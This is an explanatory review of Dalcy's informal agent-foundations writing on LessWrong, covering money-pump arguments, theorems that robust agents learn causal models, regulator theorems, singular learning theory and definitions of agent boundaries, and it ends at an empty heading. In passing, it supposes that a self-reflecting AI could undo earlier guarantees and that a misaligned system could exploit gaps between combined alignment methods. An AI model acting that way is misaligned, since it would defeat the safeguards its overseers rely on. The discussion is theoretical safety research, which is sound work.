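# Dalcy's writing on agent foundations apart from natural abstractions

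## Dalcy, the posts and the ideas they rely on

Dalcy is a student of mathematics, physics and theoretical computer science who has written since December 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site where much informal research on the safety of advanced AI first appears. Their profile lists agent foundations as a particular interest. Agent foundations is the attempt to describe mathematically what an agent is, how it reasons and chooses, and how it is part of its world. People in the field ask how a mind can reason about a world too large for it to consider in full, what it means for a physical system to have a goal, and whether a rational agent must act as if it were maximising something. Some of them think nobody can make very capable AI safe without answers to these questions. Others in AI safety prefer to study existing systems.

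Dalcy's output is small and mostly informal. It consists of a handful of full posts, several of which are questions to the site's readers, and a long page of short notes. Dalcy warns that one of the more interesting notes is "literal shower thoughts", and advises people to read another only if they have nothing better to do.

### The working vocabulary

Most of the technical writing uses the Bayes net, a graph of variables and arrows that encodes which variables are independent given which others. A lawn is enough to show how it works. Suppose rain falls on 30% of days, a timer runs the sprinkler on a random 40% of days whatever the weather, and the grass is wet whenever either has happened. The graph has one arrow from rain to wet grass and one from the sprinkler to wet grass, and the joint probability splits up to match:

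P(rain, sprinkler, wet) = P(rain) × P(sprinkler) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler)

No arrow joins rain and sprinkler, because learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other. The grass is wet on 58% of days, and seeing it wet should raise your probability of rain from 30% to about 52%. If you then learn that the sprinkler ran, that explains the wet grass, and the probability of rain drops back to 30%. So rain and sprinkler are independent in general but not given wet grass. Two arrows meeting at one variable usually indicate this pattern.

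If somebody empties a bucket of water over the lawn, the grass is just as wet, but the probability of rain stays at 30%. Emptying the bucket is an intervention, which means setting a variable, or changing the mechanism behind it, from outside the system. Wiring a rain sensor to the sprinkler's timer would be an intervention on a mechanism. A causal model also gives the results of interventions, which a Bayes net alone does not. For example, a Bayes net with arrows from wet grass to rain, from wet grass to the sprinkler and from rain to the sprinkler can reproduce the lawn's statistics exactly, given suitable probabilities. This net is valid, but read as a causal model it wrongly implies that emptying the bucket raises the probability of rain to 52%. It also needs three arrows, while the correct causal graph needs two. Dalcy later asked why the graph with fewer arrows so often turns out to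 be the causal one.

Mutual information is how much knowing one variable reduces your uncertainty about another, measured in bits. Rain and the sprinkler share none. Rain and wet grass share about 0.3 bits, out of the initial 0.88 bits of uncertainty about rain.

Regret is how far an agent's expected result falls short of the best achievable one. If the best possible watering schedule keeps the lawn alive with probability 0.95 and a gardener's schedule keeps it alive with probability 0.9, the gardener's regret is 0.05.

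A selection theorem shows that systems chosen for some kind of success, whether by evolution, a training process or a customer, must have a certain property. Dalcy keeps returning to one example, a theorem that an agent with low regret under many different interventions must have learned a causal model of its surroundings. It matters whether the property such a theorem establishes is behavioural or structural. A behavioural claim is only about which outputs a system gives for which inputs, while a structural claim is about the parts inside the system and how they produce those outputs.

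### The posts from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 Dalcy published a statement of research strategy and, in a separate post, asked for the least problematic way to learn reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward. A post on method, *Epistemic Motif of Abstract-Concrete Cycles & Domain Expansion*, followed in October. The main posts came in 2024. *When Are Results from Computational Complexity Not Too Coarse?* is about the gap between theorems on the resources computation needs and computing in practice. *Why do Minimal Bayes Nets often correspond to Causal Models of Reality?* and *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* are about causal models, and *Money Pump Arguments assume Memoryless Agents. Isn't this Unrealistic?* is about the standard defence of the axioms of rational preference. In December 2024 Dalcy published an illustrated summary of the paper *Robust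 Agents Learn Causal World Model* and a separate explanation of its proof. Dalcy then posted a question about measuring information in neural networks, followed by *Towards building blocks of ontologies* in February 2025. At the end of October 2025, Dalcy's profile showed only short notes and comments after that post.

Dalcy covers the usual topics of agent foundations unevenly. The posts deal with decision theory mainly through the preference axioms, and none is about how an agent should choose when others can predict or copy its reasoning. The discussion of embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, is mostly about finding an agent inside a larger system and deciding where it ends. Dalcy mentions logical uncertainty, which concerns what probabilities to give mathematical statements one has not yet worked out, only in passing. The autumn 2025 notes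 are about pure mathematics and the theory of learning, so they do not fill these gaps.

### Research strategy in 2023

Dalcy explained why they do this kind of theory in *Gearing Up for Long Timelines in a Hard World* (July 2023). If alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want) is hard and powerful AI comes soon, they expect disaster whatever anyone does, so they focus on futures where alignment is hard but there is time to work on it. They also doubt that findings about present models will carry over to much stronger ones. They expect that once a system begins to reflect on itself, it will weaken regularities that held in earlier systems, undoing any guarantee based on them.

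The plan then splits into two branches. One includes corrigibility, where the system accepts correction, and value alignment, where it wants what people want. In both cases, the builders let the system become more coherent and goal-directed, and trust that the result will be good. Dalcy compares this to archery, where you control the bow but can't steer the arrow after releasing it. Such trust requires guarantees that hold well outside any test conditions. Since "behavior alone can't distinguish different systems", Dalcy concludes that these guarantees have to come from a theory of what is inside the system and how it changes.

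The other branch is a fallback in case that theory never arrives. People would keep the AI specialised and well short of dangerous reasoning, and use it only to end, by ethical and cooperative means, the period in which somebody could build a catastrophic system. Dalcy took the idea from the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) and cited Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture as an existence proof against the claim that no weak system could do such a job. Calling it an existence proof is generous, because Dalcy grants in the same passage that the proposal may not be feasible in its current form, and a plan that may not work leaves open whether a weak system could do the job.

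The step from behaviour to internals matters most for the rest of Dalcy's writing, and it needs a small repair. Two systems can behave identically on every test and still differ inside, but that difference would hardly matter for safety if they also behaved identically on every input they ever met. The argument therefore needs either untested inputs or a system that keeps changing after testing. Dalcy's threat model includes both, which justifies the step. The possibility of an internal difference would not be enough to justify it alone.

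Dalcy's case for pursuing both branches is weaker. They call the branches "pretty much anticorrelated" because one serves as a backup if the other fails. But this shows only that the second branch does not depend on the success of the first, which is a weaker claim than anticorrelation. As Dalcy points out, interpretability, the study of the inner workings of trained models, would help both. Both would also suffer if alignment is as hard as the post assumes, because on that view any sufficiently difficult job pushes a system towards the goal-directed reasoning that the second branch is meant to avoid.

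Dalcy also does not say how likely the long, hard future is, and they admit that personal fit influenced the choice. AI has advanced so fast since 2023 that a bet on long timelines now looks considerably worse, but the argument about what a guarantee would require does not depend on the date.

Dalcy also favors formal guarantees in a comment on a proposal to align AI by assembling many partial methods. They argue that if every method has a complete mathematical definition, its guarantees survive the assembly, as they do for the building blocks of cryptography. With looser definitions, the combination might have faults that a misaligned system could exploit. The worry is a good one, but cryptographic guarantees don't always survive combination. Two protocols that are each provably secure alone can fail when they run side by side, and cryptographers had to develop a separate theory of composition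 to deal with this. Formal definitions let researchers ask whether a guarantee survives, but they still have to prove that it does.

The title of the October 2023 post refers to two moves, going back and forth between the abstract and the concrete, and extending an idea to a wider domain. Dalcy gives an example of how the second move can change a concept in a comment on mutual information. For two variables, three definitions agree. Mutual information is the information the variables share, the distance between their joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent, and their joint uncertainty minus whatever belongs to one variable alone. With more variables, the definitions give three different quantities, called co-information, total correlation and bound information.

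Co-information, total correlation and bound information can differ even in a simple case. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and a third variable records whether they match. Any two of these variables are independent, but together they determine the third. Co-information is −1 bit, total correlation is 1 bit and bound information is 2 bits. This contradicts Dalcy's remark that a single independent pair reduces co-information to zero, though a negative amount of shared information is no argument for the measure. Which quantity should be called mutual information depends on what it is used for. In another note, Dalcy says they have come to put less weight on definitions that rest on axioms alone, after looking at the many rival ways of dividing information among several sources, each with its own plausible axioms.

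Dalcy makes a related point about the axiom of choice, the assumption that one can always pick a member from every set in a collection of non-empty sets. They say that working without it often reveals distinct structures that the axiom collapses into one. But they agree that in most fields mathematicians get more insight for their effort by using it.

### Study notes and the turn to mathematics

Dalcy once asked for a technical introduction to decision theory and game theory for alignment researchers, guessing that undergraduate textbooks leave out logical decision theory, in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a computation that others may also be running. A reader passed on *An Introduction to Decision Theory* and *Game Theory: An Introduction* from the research guide of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation long associated with agent foundations, but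 had read neither book. Both are standard textbooks, so they did not really meet the request.

Dalcy had better sources on Bayes nets. They sketched a table of contents for a series of posts, to be written "in the far far future" and based mostly on Daphne Koller and Nir Friedman's textbook. For causal models, they read Judea Pearl's *Causality*. Dalcy thought chapter 2, on inferring causal structure from purely observational data, was the best part of the book, and was indignant that Pearl steers readers past it in the preface.

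Dalcy also complained about the volume of alignment posts. Keeping up with them and summarising them took most of Dalcy's time, and they had slipped into reading passively and thinking little for themselves. The study diary they began in September 2025 looks like a remedy. They were working through four textbooks, on smooth manifolds, topology, algebraic geometry and Lie groups, and planned to do most of the exercises. They reported their progress publicly to help them stick to the plan. Some of this was immediately useful, because gaps in their knowledge of representation theory kept holding up their recent work. The longer-term aim was to learn the mathematics of structural stability, which they had chosen by working backwards from what good alignment theory might need.

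The most substantial note of that autumn is on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings can give the same predictions. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, is lower where the best settings are more degenerate, roughly where more nearby settings fit almost as well. A Bayesian learner comes to favour these settings. Dalcy understood how a model's design could produce degeneracy, but wanted to know how structure in the data could produce it.

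Their answer has two steps. If the data have a symmetry, a model that fits them perfectly has it as well. And if the model can imitate a change in its inputs by a change in its parameters, the symmetry turns into a way of moving the parameters without affecting the fit. Dalcy's toy version is a family of distributions

p(x | θ) ∝ exp(θ · T(x)),

where T is a fixed list of features that transforms along with x. Moving x by an element g of the symmetry group then has the same effect as moving θ by a matching transformation. Dalcy concludes that an upper bound on the learning coefficient falls by a quarter of the group's dimension.

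This is too strong as stated. One counterexample is the family of distributions on a disc with density proportional to exp(θ · x). Its only rotationally symmetric member is the flat one, at θ = 0, and rotating zero gives zero, so the symmetry adds no new direction and the bound doesn't change. The conclusion requires a symmetry that moves the best parameters. Dalcy worried instead that the toy model is unrealistic because its features respect the symmetry at every parameter setting. They suggest letting T depend on parameters of its own, so that only some of the perfect solutions treat the data symmetrically, and they expect a Bayesian learner to prefer those. This version could avoid the problem in the disc example if the features become redundant at the symmetric solutions, but that remains to be proved.

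## What theorems about preferences and performance prove about an agent

The guarantees Dalcy asked for in 2023 were about what is inside a system. The best-known theorems in agent foundations start from the outside, with an agent's choices. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles obey four axioms, there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

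expected utility = Σ P(outcome) × u(outcome)

One of the axioms, transitivity, requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to also prefer A to C. The usual defence is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent violating the axiom would accept one by one, though together they are certain to leave it worse off.

### Money pumps and souring

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A. It pays $1 to swap A for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. It now has A again and is $3 poorer.

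In a note of 13 August 2024, Dalcy pointed out that the argument tacitly assumes the agent still prefers the new item in each trade after paying the dollar. More generally, whenever the agent prefers X to Y, there must be a version of X that is slightly worse in some respect the agent cares about (a "souring" of X) but that it still prefers to Y. So the argument needs something like money, a resource the agent always minds losing and can lose in small enough amounts.

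This premise can fail. An agent that cares only about which of A, B and C it holds will trade in a circle forever without losing anything it values. An agent that puts money before everything else will refuse every trade, because no difference between A and C is worth a cent to it. The money pump also fails if the agent would pay only 50 cents to trade A for C and the smallest coin is a dollar. You could avoid the coin problem by charging the agent a 10% chance of losing a dollar, but this assumes that a small enough chance of a loss never reverses a preference. That assumption is continuity, another of the four axioms. People and companies mostly satisfy the premise anyway, but it is less obvious that an arbitrary trained system would.

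### Does it matter what the agent remembers?

Three days later, in *Money Pump Arguments assume Memoryless Agents. Isn't this Unrealistic?*, Dalcy raised a different objection, that an agent with a memory could notice it was paying to return to where it began. Suppose the agent never accepts anything worse than what it has already given up. It pays $1 to swap A for C. When offered B for another dollar, it refuses, because it gave up A and prefers A to B. It ends up with C and one dollar less, which it prefers to its starting position. Its preferences are still circular, but it loses no more money.

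Foresight also stops this pump, if a refusal ends the offers. The agent foresees that if it accepts the second trade, it will also accept the last and end up with A and $3 less, so it stops at C. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives a pump that works on agents that look ahead. The agent can take A minus a dollar, or wait. If it waits, it can take B, or wait again and choose between A and C. At the last step it would choose C, so at the step before it would take B. Knowing that, it takes A minus a dollar at the start. It could have had A without paying by waiting twice and then choosing A.

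The memory rule also defeats this pump. The agent won't accept B after turning down A minus a dollar, or C after turning down B, so it waits twice and takes A.

Gustafsson blocks this escape with decision-tree separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what can still happen. An agent can remember everything and still obey this principle, so "memoryless" doesn't quite describe what the argument assumes. The dispute is over whether lost options should count. Defenders of resolute choice, notably the philosopher Edward McClennen, think a rational agent can make a plan and stick to it, even when it would otherwise choose differently. Their critics ask why an agent that prefers C to A, and can have C, should take A because of offers that no longer exist, and the resolute agent's best answer is that it ends up with a dollar more.

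Another way out is to count "C after turning down B" as a different outcome from plain C. Preferences over these longer descriptions need not be circular. But if descriptions can include the whole history, almost any behaviour satisfies the axioms, and the theorem rules out very little.

Separability remains defensible as a claim about rationality, but Dalcy's objection seems largely right when separability is used to predict how trained systems behave. Training that rewards the final result discourages whole plans that lose money, but not circular preferences that memory keeps harmless.

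### Recovering a causal model from choices

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* starts from performance instead. Researchers already knew that an agent with a causal model can work out the best policy. Richens and Everitt asked the converse question of whether an agent that copes with many changes in its surroundings must have learned a causal model, or could rely on other regularities.

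Dalcy's summary of *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* (2024) gives the formal setting. The world is a causal model containing a decision D, a utility U and various chance variables. The agent is a policy oracle, a function that takes an intervention σ and returns a policy, which is a rule for choosing D from whatever the agent can observe. The oracle has regret of at most δ if, for every allowed σ,

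E[U under the agent's policy] ≥ E[U under the best policy] − δ.

The allowed interventions include changing a variable's value by a fixed rule, such as adding 2 to it or setting it to zero, and choosing at random between several such changes. Richens and Everitt could not allow every change to a variable's mechanism, because some would give the variable new causes, and you would need to know the causal graph already to avoid creating a loop. Dalcy still thought the class uncomfortably broad, since random mixtures can give a variable any distribution, and fewer real agents qualify when they have to handle more interventions.

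The main theorem covers agents with zero regret. In almost all worlds that meet two assumptions, an observer who knows the utility function and the list of variables can query the agent to recover the causal graph of everything upstream of utility, along with all its probabilities. "Almost all" excludes worlds with coincidences such as exact ties between two decisions. A second theorem covers small positive regret, where the observer recovers part of the graph and the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ.

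One of the two assumptions, a mild one, is that the best policy depends on the probabilities in the world. Otherwise the agent could do well by always doing the same thing. The other is that the decision doesn't affect anything else that affects utility.

To illustrate the method, suppose a gardener decides each morning, without seeing the sky, whether to water the lawn. The gardener scores 1 for watering on a dry day or not watering on a rainy day, and 0 otherwise. The sky is cloudy on 40% of days. Rain falls on 60% of cloudy days and 10% of clear days, which comes to 30% of all days. The observer knows the scoring rule but none of these percentages.

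The observer tells the gardener that with probability q nobody will interfere with the weather, and that otherwise somebody will make it rain. The chance of rain is then 0.3q + (1 − q). A perfect gardener waters when this is below one half, so the decision switches at q = 1/1.4, or about 0.714. The observer finds the switching point by trying many values of q, and then solves for the natural chance of rain:

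P(rain) = 1 − 1/(2 × 0.714) = 0.3

Next the observer fixes the sky as clear and repeats the procedure. The switch comes at q = 0.556, which gives a 10% chance of rain. With the sky fixed as cloudy, rain is more likely than not, so the observer mixes in forced dry weather instead. The switch then comes at q = 0.833, which gives a 60% chance of rain. Changing only the clouds has changed the chance of rain, so there must be an arrow from clouds to rain. The observer can then solve 0.3 = 0.6c + 0.1(1 − c) to find that the chance of clouds, c, is 40%.

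Dalcy's *Proof Explained for "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* (2024) works through the general proof, which does the same thing for longer chains. The proof moves outwards from utility one variable at a time, holding everything off the path fixed and using the probabilities already recovered to solve for those of the next variable.

Now suppose the gardener has regret of up to 0.05. The switch can come anywhere between q = 0.679 and q = 0.75, so the observer's estimate of rain can be anywhere from 26% to 33%. The observer can be sure of an arrow only after seeing a change too big for such errors to explain, and may therefore miss weak influences.

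Dalcy's proof post also lists three conditions that the second theorem seems to assume without stating, though Dalcy says they may follow from the stated ones. Near-optimal policies must still be deterministic, the regret bound must hold in every situation the agent can observe and not just on average, and the switching points must be slightly shifted versions of the perfect agent's. The last condition isn't needed in the gardener's case, because a gardener who switched back and forth several times could do so only between 0.679 and 0.75, and every switch would give an estimate within the same limits.

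The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment is a more serious limit. In reality, watering a lawn works by wetting the grass, and the theorem no longer applies once the model includes wet grass as a variable between the decision and the utility. When Dalcy noted this limit in June 2024, they added that Richens and Everitt expected to be able to relax it. A reader suggested dropping the assumption and claiming only that the agent models the variables that are upstream of utility but not downstream of the decision. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, later proved a version for agents whose actions affect their environment, again by querying optimal policy oracles.

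In the summary, Dalcy also objects that real agents have to discover changes through their senses, while the oracle receives the intervention directly. One of the paper's authors replied that coping with an unknown change is strictly harder than coping with a known one, so any agent that copes using only its senses must have learned the model too. The inference is valid, but it may apply to very few agents, because the proof hides the decision's inputs from the agent. A gardener who can't see the sky and doesn't know q can't know when to switch.

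### From behaviour to structure

Suppose the gardener knows nothing about weather and carries a card that lists the numbers 0.714, 0.556 and 0.833 and when to use each. The gardener's choices are perfect, and the observer recovers the full causal model from them. The card contains that model in the sense that anyone could calculate it from the three numbers, but no part of the card represents clouds or rain, and the gardener never reasons from one to the other.

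Dalcy therefore thinks "world model" is a misleading name for the model recovered by the theorem. The theorem is about behaviour, while having a world model depends on the agent's structure, roughly on whether it uses a distinct part that represents the world when it thinks. The recovered model also depends on which variables the observer chooses. You could question a person or a language model about sodium intake and blood pressure, and then about dietary habits and life expectancy, and get two different causal graphs. Dalcy thinks this would be a very good way to find out what somebody implicitly believes about causes, though it would not show how they store those beliefs.

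Dalcy had changed their mind about this. In June 2024, they thought Richens and Everitt had shown that agents must represent a causal model internally. They also thought the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, was only about inputs and outputs. They reversed both judgements on 18 October 2024. Both positions appear in Dalcy's short notes, on the page that opens with *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time*.

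Wentworth's theorem improves on the good regulator theorem, an old result in cybernetics. In Dalcy's version of the old theorem, a regulator that keeps a system as predictable as possible, without adding needless noise, must behave as a function of the system's state. This leaves open whether the regulator works out that state internally. Wentworth splits the regulator in two. The first part receives evidence X and passes a message to the second, which also receives a choice of which of many games to play. For the regulator to do well in all the games, the message must carry the probability of each possible state given X, s ↦ P(S = s | X).

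Suppose the gardener reads a barometer in the morning and leaves a note for a colleague, who learns only in the evening whether the job is watering, painting or harvesting. Each job is worth doing at a different chance of rain, so a note reading "don't water" is no longer enough. The note has to convey the chance of rain. Copying the barometer reading would also work, so the exact result holds only if the note contains no unnecessary information.

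Here the theorem does establish something about the regulator's internal structure, because it assumes that the regulator has two parts. Dalcy concluded in October that a structural result needs an agent with more structure than a single node in a Bayes net. That seems right, but the June reading was not simply a mistake, because the early part of the regulator is still a black box and we learn only what it sends. A structural theorem about a whole system can consist of behavioural theorems about its parts, and it is useful only if the real system divides in the same way.

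### Dalcy's proposal and the replies

Dalcy's October note includes what they call a five-minute attempt at a better theorem. It models the agent as an unknown causal graph, with some nodes for inputs and outputs, connected to the environment's graph. The aim would be to prove that if the agent has low regret, its graph must be an approximate abstraction of the environment's graph. Dalcy guessed that the match would be best near the inputs, outputs and utility, and worse further away.

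An abstraction map between two causal models sends states and interventions in the detailed model to states and interventions in the coarse one. The map is exact if intervening in the detailed model and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then intervening in the coarse model. The approximation error is the gap between the two results. For the gardener, you would switch on whatever in their head represents clouds and see whether the part that represents rain responds as real rain does to clouds, a test the card would fail.

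In another of the notes, Dalcy proposes plotting the smallest possible error against the number of nodes in the coarse model. For two groups of two people, they expect two or four nodes to work well and three to add little. They also noticed that a single node can achieve zero error if it has a separate value for every possible state of the detailed model. An agent consisting of one enormous node would likewise satisfy the October proposal trivially, so the theorem needs some limit on size or complexity.

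One reader's reply suggests such a limit. Many different programs can compute the same function, so a program is already a structural description, and its length measures its complexity. For a question about any one of 30 two-valued variables, the gardener's card could need an entry for every setting of the other 29. That is more than 500 million entries, too many for a short program to contain. The reader proposed measuring how far a system is from a model agent by the length of the instructions needed to turn one into the other. They argued that if a program acts like the model agent and is only slightly longer, it is probably a slight variation on it, but admitted that this argument needed about 200 pages of clarification.

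The same reader suggested proving the behavioural result first, then adding a structural assumption to get the structural one. The second step would rely largely on simplicity. If you fill a fixed length of code at random and the program ignores whatever follows its end, a program ten bits shorter than another turns up 1,024 times as often. The reader recognised that a quite different program of similar length might still behave the same way. Training also may not resemble filling in code at random.

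Another reply drew on computational mechanics, which studies the states a predictor needs to track, to argue that an optimal predictor must contain and use a particular set of belief states. Jeremy Gillen, another commenter, favoured making more assumptions in general, because people who assume too little often decide that something is impossible when they only need to use the structure of the problem. Gillen also warned that it is easy to simplify a problem until the answer is useless. Somebody objected that a valid proof stays valid when you add assumptions. That is true, but a proof that no method solves every case need not rule out a method for the cases that satisfy the new assumption.

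The broader question, stated in Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024), is under what conditions agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure, and whether those conditions occur naturally. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) does not settle it. The paper proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of long, multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment, and it extracts the predictions from the agent's choices. The proof no longer needs an oracle that is told about interventions, but Dalcy's distinction still applies to it.

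### Telling apart systems that behave the same

Singular learning theory offers a way to prefer one internal structure over another without any difference in behaviour. Dalcy already used it as an example in October 2024, because it treats a system as a function with many parameters instead of a single node. For a large number n of data points, a Bayesian learner gives the region around a solution a weight of roughly

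exp(−nL) × n^(−λ),

where L is the average loss and λ is the local learning coefficient. If two solutions fit equally well but one has a coefficient lower by a half, a million data points favour it by about 1,000 to 1.

*Programs as Singularities* (2025), a paper by Daniel Murfet and Will Troiani, applies this to algorithms. It places ordinary Turing machines, which are discrete, in a continuous space of noisy ones, so that each machine becomes a point with its own local geometry. Two algorithms that give identical answers can have different geometries, so a Bayesian learner can favour one of them. In autumn 2025 Dalcy compared this construction to the common practice in category theory of studying objects by placing them in a larger, better-behaved collection.

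Dalcy's own contribution is the September 2025 note on symmetry, written after discussions with Murfet. A proof that learning favours solutions whose internal workings treat the data symmetrically would be a structural selection theorem of the kind Dalcy wanted. A reader who had tried something similar replied that the hard part is finding important data symmetries that a network can imitate by changing its parameters. This is easy when the data vary in only a few directions, and the reader had once hoped to reduce almost every other symmetry to that case, but no longer believed it was possible.

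Dalcy answered that they expected only particular algorithms, not most settings of a network, to have this property. That difference would let the theory explain why training favours those algorithms. They also suggested adding or destroying a symmetry in the data and measuring how the learning coefficient changes, to work out how much of the coefficient comes from each source. This experiment would at least show whether the effect occurs outside the toy model.

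These results are about fitting data, while Richens and Everitt's theorem is about acting with low regret. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) begins to connect the two by extending the main formulas of singular learning theory to reinforcement learning, using a generalised form of Bayesian inference that incorporates rewards. In principle, the geometry could then favour one of two policies with the same regret. But the extension describes an idealised learner. Dalcy cautioned in October 2024 that nobody had yet justified treating ordinary gradient-based training as if it were Bayesian, and that caveat still applies.

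## How to tell that part of a system is an agent

The theorems about performance take as given which part of the world is the agent. In July 2024 Dalcy set the goal of finding an algorithm that could work this out by observing a dynamical system and experimenting on it. The algorithm would return the agents in the system, what each one wants, how they relate strategically, and what would happen if somebody intervened on them. Dalcy wanted it to work on moving patterns in a cellular automaton, on players in Minecraft when given only a coarse version of the game's physical state, and on agent-like parts inside a language model. They hoped that people could use the result to control a large AI system through the agents inside it. Dalcy describes the goal, and most of their thinking about how to reach it, in the notes that open with *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl’s Theory of Time*.

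### Boundaries as limits on information flow

Andrew Critch, a researcher in AI safety, starts from living things and splits the state of the world into four parts. For a bacterium, the viscera V are everything inside the cell. The passive boundary P is the part of its surface that the outside mainly controls, such as its receptors. The active boundary A is the part that the inside mainly controls, such as the tail it swims with. The environment E is everything else. Critch allows any reversible way of rewriting the full state as four variables, so the parts need not be regions of space.

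Critch measures leaks into the system as

infiltration = Agg_t I(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1} ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t),

where I is mutual information and Agg combines the time steps, for instance by averaging. This is how much the environment now tells you about the inside and the active boundary a moment later, if you already know the inside and the whole boundary now. Exfiltration is the matching quantity for leaks outwards. A sealed box has few leaks too, so Critch adds that the inside and the boundary must together make decisions that keep the boundary in existence.

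Suppose the environment is a fair coin tossed at every step. The passive boundary shows the previous toss, and the active boundary does nothing. If the inside copies the coin directly, infiltration is 1 bit per step. If it copies only the passive boundary, infiltration is 0. With a two-headed coin, infiltration is also 0 for the direct copier, although it still bypasses the boundary just as much. With a coin that lands heads 99% of the time, the direct copier's infiltration is 0.08 bits per step.

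Dalcy at first thought standard deep learning could find these boundaries. One neural network would translate the raw state into V, A, P and E, and another would translate it back, to check that no information had been lost. Training would adjust the translation to minimise estimates of infiltration and exfiltration, and a further network would then learn the system's policy. Dalcy proposed trying this on cellular automata, grids in which every cell follows the same local rule, such as the Game of Life and its smoother relative Lenia. One grid would hold only random debris, and another would hold a glider, a pattern that travels while keeping its shape, chosen to withstand noise. Lower estimates should be possible on the grid with the glider. Dalcy also suggested scrambling the positions of the cells, so that the networks couldn't succeed just by relying on boundaries to surround connected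 patches.

They dropped the plan the same day. The formula needs a probability distribution over whole histories of the world, and Dalcy could find no neutral way to choose one. If the histories contain only a glider crossing an empty grid, many other ways of dividing so simple a world probably score well too. Dalcy called this "accidental boundary-ness", and the two-headed coin is a very small example. Adding histories in which the glider dodges bullets would rule out these accidental boundaries, but somebody has to decide to include the bullets and to leave out starting conditions that make everything decay into noise.

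Dalcy concluded that the distribution should come from stable mechanisms in the world, such as a gun that fires in random directions or a scarce supply of food. It is then easier to start from a causal model of those mechanisms and intervene on it. For example, you can set the two-headed coin to tails and see the inside of the direct copier change.

This is a good diagnosis, but it doesn't remove the choice. The only mechanism at the level of Lenia's cells is the update rule. A gun is just a pattern in the starting grid, and anyone who calls it a mechanism is already using a coarser model that includes guns. Some interventions would destroy any glider, so you also have to say which interventions count.

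A reader asked whether mutual information and causality might be linked. Dalcy had found nothing in a quick search and guessed that boundaries need a separate measure for each. Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani had already proposed a link in *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (2008). Their measure uses the probabilities you get by setting variables instead of observing them. It still weights each setting by how often it would occur naturally, so the two-headed coin scores 0 on this measure too. Giving heads and tails equal weight would restore the 1 bit.

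### Markov blankets and causal blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes what is inside it independent of what is outside, once you know the blanket's values. Abram Demski, who also works on agent foundations, argued that it can't mark the boundary of an agent, because agents move. For example, a grasshopper may jump left or right. If the variables describe small regions of space at each moment, a blanket is a fixed set of regions. No fixed set would enclose only the grasshopper whichever way it jumped.

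In *All of Dalcy's Comments + Replies*, Dalcy answered that Critch defines the boundary as a function of the world's state, so the boundary can pick out different regions depending on where the grasshopper is. Demski replied that Critch's approximate boundaries may not be Markov blankets at all, and asked what conditional independence means when the choice of variables depends on the state. Demski suspected that Dalcy's idea would turn into John Wentworth's idea of using variables like the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin is. Demski withdrew the original argument in light of Wentworth's point.

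So Markov blankets can follow a moving agent, but only if you find the right functions of the state, and finding them is most of the original problem. It is also unclear how skin temperature fits into a causal graph of regions. Dalcy suggested using an abstraction map, of the kind they later wanted for structural theorems, so that an intervention on skin temperature would correspond to specific interventions on the regions.

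Memory causes a different problem. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, point out that if a Markov blanket separates inside from outside at a single moment, the two sides can't share more information than the inside shares with the blanket. Suppose a gardener remembers last night's rain, which also left a puddle down the road, but is neither looking at the puddle nor acting on the memory. The memory and the puddle share information that is nowhere in the blanket, which a Markov blanket doesn't allow. Dalcy noticed that this objection doesn't seem to apply to Critch's conditions. They link one moment to the next, so a memory that simply persists adds no infiltration.

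Rosas and colleagues build their alternative from any two interacting processes, X and Y. They put two pasts of X, x and x′, in the same group if

p(next y | x, y) = p(next y | x′, y)

for every past y of Y and every possible next step. Which group X's past belongs to is then all that Y's next step depends on, apart from Y's own past, and this is the active part of the causal blanket. The same construction with X and Y exchanged gives the sensory part. Every pair of processes has exactly one causal blanket, up to relabelling.

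That generality makes causal blankets less useful for finding agents, because a rock and a river have one too. Rosas and colleagues therefore also measure the information that the blanket leaves out, which the next steps of X and Y share even when you know both pasts. If two screens show the same new coin toss at each step, neither screen's past helps you predict the other, so the blanket is empty, but the screens still share 1 bit per step. Dalcy read this quantity as a measure of how boundary-like a division is. But two screens showing unrelated tosses get a perfect score of 0 even though neither is an agent.

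### Compact models of a process

The idea of grouping pasts by what they predict comes from computational mechanics. Suppose a source prints 0s and 1s at random, except that it always prints a 0 after a 1. Its infinitely many possible pasts fall into two groups, those ending in 0 and those ending in 1. These groups and the transitions between them form an epsilon-machine, the smallest model that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. An epsilon transducer is the version for a system with inputs and outputs.

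Dalcy wondered whether an agent and its environment could be two transducers, each feeding its output to the other. They also imagined choosing a region of a trained network and reconstructing its transducer from data. They had the impression that academics had worked far more on the theory than on reconstruction from noisy, real data. Dalcy was also excited by an early proposal to build epsilon-machines on top of epsilon-machines for increasingly compact descriptions, but knew of almost no progress on it since.

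A reader replied that exact reconstruction is most likely intractable in realistic cases, though they knew of no precise theorem showing this. Even a system with one binary input has more than a million possible input sequences of length 20. The reader thought approximate methods would have to exploit the special structure of real data and networks, but still considered transducers the most promising part of the field for agent foundations.

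Dalcy asked whether computational mechanics has an interventional version. Transducers partly provide one, since an experimenter can choose their inputs. But a transducer already includes the response to every possible history of inputs, so it stays the same however the environment changes. Describing an agent as a transducer therefore can't show its policy adapting.

### Testing whether a system adapts

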